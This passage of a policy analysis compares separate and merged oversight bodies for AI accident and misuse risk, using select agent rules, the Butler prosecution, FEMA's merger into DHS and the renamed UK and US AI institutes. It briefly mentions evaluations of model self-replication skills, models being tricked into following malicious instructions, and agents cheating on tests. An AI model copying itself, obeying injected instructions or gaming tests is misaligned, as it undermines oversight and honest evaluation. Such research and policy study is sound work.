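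For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) talked to researchers, public health laboratories and companies to find less obvious drawbacks of security rules. Many institutions had reduced the number of people in their select agent programmes and taken fewer visiting scientists to save money on vetting. Others had given up the research entirely, and universities that do so also stop training students who might have been useful in an outbreak. Delays can push researchers towards unregulated organisms, and some researchers may take their skills abroad.

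Berger and colleagues didn't estimate how common any of this was. They spoke to a limited number of people and found little or no quantitative data on the indirect costs. Many of the remedies they collected would keep the rules but make them easier to follow, for example by giving laboratories dedicated money for compliance and making inspectors more consistent.

The president's order on gain-of-function research, under which NIH has paused or ended projects since 2025, has probably done similar harm to research. A virologist whose project stops for a year may lose the one colleague who knew how to do the experiment, and restoring the grant won't bring that person back. But security accounts for only part of this harm, because the order and the policy that followed in July 2026 were also meant to prevent accidents.

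### The Butler prosecution

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. He then signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed them, but later said FBI agents had persuaded him to sign it. Prosecutors brought 69 charges, most of them months after his arrest. In December a jury convicted him on 47, according to Miller's *Thomas Butler convicted*. The jury acquitted him of smuggling plague samples and of lying to the FBI about them, but found him guilty of fraud and of shipping samples improperly.

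Miller explains in *Thomas Butler loses appeal* that the fraud involved consulting work for drug companies that had nothing to do with the missing vials. Butler received two years in prison, a $15,000 fine and an order to pay $38,000 in restitution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare* (2004). He also agreed to retire and give up his medical licence. An appeals court unanimously upheld the conviction and sentence.

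Four Nobel laureates condemned the prosecution before the verdict. They said the Justice Department's determination to jail Butler sent a strong message to scientists, according to Miller, in *Nobel Laureates declare support for Butler*. Murray, Anderson and colleagues, writing in his defence in *Destroying the life and career of a valued physician scientist*, stress that the investigation began with his own voluntary report. Prosecutors could fairly reply that a jury found him guilty of real offences.

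The select agent rules had little to do with the case, though it is often used as an example of the harm they do. According to The Scientist's *Of cuffs and custodians*, the first indictment didn't accuse Butler of terrorism or of breaking the new regulations, which took effect the month after his report. But a scientist who notices a missing vial may care more about what happened to Butler after his report than about the legal details.

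Scientists still reported losses after Butler's prosecution. From 2004 to 2010, the select agent programme received 88 reports of losses and 639 of releases, though nobody knows how many other scientists didn't report theirs. A separate accident office wouldn't have protected Butler if it had to tell the FBI about missing plague bacteria. Even Canada's protection for people who report incidents might not have helped him much, because most of his convictions were for other conduct.

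### What the select agent rules achieved

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looks for lessons for AI regulation in the select agent programme. It found that officials suspended or revoked ten organisations' registrations for serious violations between 2003 and 2016. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this a reasonably high number because only about 300 organisations were registered in 2016, but it averages less than one suspension or revocation a year.

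From January 2014 to December 2021, the programme received 113 requests for work that might need special permission, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs. Twenty met the definition of a restricted experiment, and officials refused eight of those because the results could have made a human disease harder to control. These refusals reduced both accident and misuse risk, because a drug-resistant germ would be dangerous whether somebody spilled or stole it.

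Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably made the country safer. They interviewed three former CDC officials, who all thought registration worked, although one said a colleague was facing a year's wait for approval. All three had years of experience with the programme, so they may be inclined to think well of it. Nobody can observe what the ten organisations would have done if they had kept their registrations, or whether anyone would have misused the results of the eight experiments.

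None of the 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 described a theft. The rules may have deterred thieves, or very few people may have wanted to steal a pathogen. Many select agents occur in nature, and the rules can't stop someone with microbiological training from collecting them there.

The rules could still be worth their cost even if they rarely prevented a disaster. Suppose they cost laboratories and the government $200 million a year, and a successful attack or serious leak would do $10 billion of damage. The rules would then pay for themselves by preventing one such event every 50 years. Nobody could tell from records of suspensions and refusals whether the rules were preventing that many.

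### FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security

The multitask model predicts that an agency will neglect accident prevention if the politicians who oversee it reward security work more. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which deals with hurricanes, floods and other disasters, provides a partial test. It was independent until 2003, when it joined 21 other agencies in the new Department of Homeland Security. Floods resemble accidents in that no attacker causes them, although they are not quite the same thing.

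The new department's grants to local fire, police and emergency services strongly favoured terrorism preparedness. GAO found that in fiscal year 2005, Congress provided almost $2.4 billion for the three largest terrorism programmes and about $960 million for programmes that covered all hazards. One of the terrorism programmes, for large cities, had grown from about $21 million in 2001 to $885 million.

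All-hazards funding also grew until 2005, though more slowly, so this was not crowding out in the strict sense. The administration's proposal for 2006 would have raised terrorism grants to about $2.6 billion and cut all-hazards grants to about $720 million, reducing the all-hazards share from roughly 29% to just over 21%. Grants to fire departments would have fallen to $500 million, from $750 million in 2004.

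Many local officials thought the balance between terrorism and other hazards was wrong. GAO asked fire, police and other emergency agencies whether the department's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, and 31 of the 39 that answered said no. Officials in ten agencies pointed out that they were much more likely to face a hurricane, flood or wildfire than terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

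But money spent preparing for terrorism can also help with other disasters. The department had listed 36 abilities that the country needed in an emergency, and GAO judged that 30 of them applied to every kind of emergency. A team that buys decontamination equipment in case of a chemical attack can also use it when a lorry spills chlorine. Five of the six abilities that applied only to terrorism concerned prevention, such as analysing intelligence. Security money at an AI agency might likewise improve emergency response but do little to prevent accidents.

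*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuellar and Weingast, 2006) argues that the merger was partly designed to weaken the agencies' older work. President George W. Bush first opposed a new department, then proposed a much larger one than anyone else had and promised that it would need no extra money overall. Agencies therefore received security duties without the budgets to carry them out, and had to take resources from their older work.

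As evidence of motive, Cohen and colleagues point out that the White House was willing to consider including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration in the merger. They find this hard to explain unless the White House wanted to affect those agencies' other work, but they leave open how far the president's advisers planned such effects. They also conclude that the merger damaged security itself. Their explanation for that damage doesn't depend on the president's motives, because a merger with no new money would have had much the same effect on an agency's staff even if everyone involved had meant well.

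Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005, weeks after GAO published its figures, and killed more than a thousand people. Many critics blamed the slow federal response on FEMA's move into the new department. Emergency managers in the region also complained that the department had taken preparedness away from FEMA, so one set of officials planned for disasters and another responded to them. That was a cost of separation, even though it happened inside a merged department. The Heritage Foundation argued that many criticisms of FEMA were unfounded but accepted that the country was not ready for a catastrophe.

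In 2006 Congress returned most preparedness work to FEMA and limited the Department of Homeland Security's power to take away FEMA's functions and resources, but left FEMA in the department. FEMA was among the department's highest-spending divisions in fiscal year 2025, according to the non-profit USAFacts. That doesn't prove the protections worked, because much of FEMA's money pays for disaster relief rather than prevention.

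FEMA's experience is fairly good evidence that security programs can receive most of the new money in a merged department. It is weaker evidence that the merger caused this, because Congress would probably have spent far more on counterterrorism after September 2001 even if FEMA had remained independent.

### The renamed AI institutes

If security crowds out accident prevention, we would expect the British and American AI institutes to have done less work on loss of control after they dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

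Britain's institute began in November 2023 with plans to study dangerous abilities, harms to society such as biased outputs, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote that the renamed institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing.

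Kyle kept loss of control as a concern. He wrote that people must consider possible risks "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, and that Britain must not ignore them. But he said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

The institute's later work is consistent with the letter. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining computing power and its own weights. In July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

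RepliBench came out two months after the renaming, so most of the work must have begun earlier. The Alignment Project is better evidence, because the institute committed new money to it after the renaming. But publications are an imperfect guide to how staff spend their time. The institute may keep more of its findings secret on weapons and cyberattacks than on loss of control, which would make loss of control look like a larger part of its work than it is.

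The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the decision to exclude bias. A benefits office's AI system can wrongly reject disabled applicants without being attacked or escaping human control. The renaming moved the AI Security Institute further from ordinary failures like this one. Whether anyone now neglects them depends on how well Kyle's other programmes address them.

The American institute changed more, but it had always done less on loss of control. Its 2024 plans covered national security, public safety and individual rights, but its main draft guidance for developers was about misuse. It and the British institute tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models mainly on biology, cyberattacks and software development. Software development has some bearing on loss of control, since a model that is good at AI research could help build its successors.

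In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He asked it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that the models were much easier than American ones to trick into following malicious instructions, and it also measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

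Some related work continued. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House asked the centre to collaborate with a defence research agency on understanding how models work and keeping them under control. The centre has also studied agents that cheat on tests, which can be a sign of misalignment. But Uuk and colleagues' description of the centre as working mainly on weapons and cybersecurity still fits.

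| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse work after renaming | Expanded, with a new team on crime | Remained the main task, with more attention to foreign models |
| Loss-of-control work | Continued, with new money for alignment research | Small before and after |
| Work on bias and similar harms | Left to other programmes | No longer a priority |

The two institutes took similar names within four months of each other, but their priorities diverged. Money may be part of the reason, because the British institute has had about £66 million a year, several times what Congress has given the American one, and so could add a crime team without closing another. Politics also mattered. Kyle explicitly kept loss of control in the British remit, while Lutnick's priorities were mostly misuse and competition with China. Calling the subject "security" may even have helped protect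 loss-of-control research from politicians who disliked the word "safety", though nobody has tested this.

### Duplication against crowding out

Separate bodies and merged ones are expensive in different ways, and few of the costs have reliable figures.

| Cost | Arrangement | Best evidence | Measured or argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated inspections and paperwork | Separate bodies | One US institution's compliance bill of more than $1 million a year, for all its obligations | The bill is measured; the saving from a merger is argued |
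| Cases that no body takes | Separate bodies | The Reedley warehouse | Seen in individual cases; nobody knows how common they are |
| Security crowding out other work | Single authority | Terrorism's share of US emergency grants after 2001 | The spending is measured; the effect of merging is argued |
| Secrecy spreading to accident findings | Single authority | The US law that restricts disclosure of individual select agent reports | The restriction is documented; the harm is argued |
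| A single point of failure | Single authority | Kyle's removal of bias from the British institute's remit | Seen in individual cases; the typical harm is argued |

Secrecy is the easiest of these to avoid. Canada's published accident figures show that a single authority doesn't have to treat every report as a security secret. The single point of failure is harder to remove. A minister who can change a joint institute's remit with a letter can weaken its work on both risks at once, whereas closing two bodies would take two decisions. A statute would make the joint institute harder to weaken, but it could protect two bodies just as well.

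Separate offices duplicate some work, while a merged office may let misuse work crowd out accident work, so the choice between them depends on how large each problem is. Suppose an accident office and a misuse office each have 50 staff, and each needs ten of them for the same support work, such as obtaining access to models and setting up tests. That leaves 40 people to work on accidents and 40 on misuse. A merged office of 100 would need only one support team of ten, leaving 90 people to work on accidents and misuse combined.

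If the merged office divided those 90 people equally, 45 would work on accidents, five more than before. Accident prevention would lose people only if its share fell below 44%, which could easily happen after a frightening attack. If accidents received the same share as all-hazards programmes did in the 2005 emergency grants, about 29%, only 26 people would work on them instead of 40.

The grants were an extreme case, coming soon after the deadliest terrorist attack in American history, and they could equally have left a separate accident office short of money. But the example suggests that a law creating a single authority would need to reserve staff for accident prevention. Guaranteeing it 45% of the working staff would keep nearly all the savings from the merger and leave accident work slightly better staffed than it would be in a separate office. The guarantee would be less useful if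 most of the danger came from attackers, because the authority couldn't move those people to security work.
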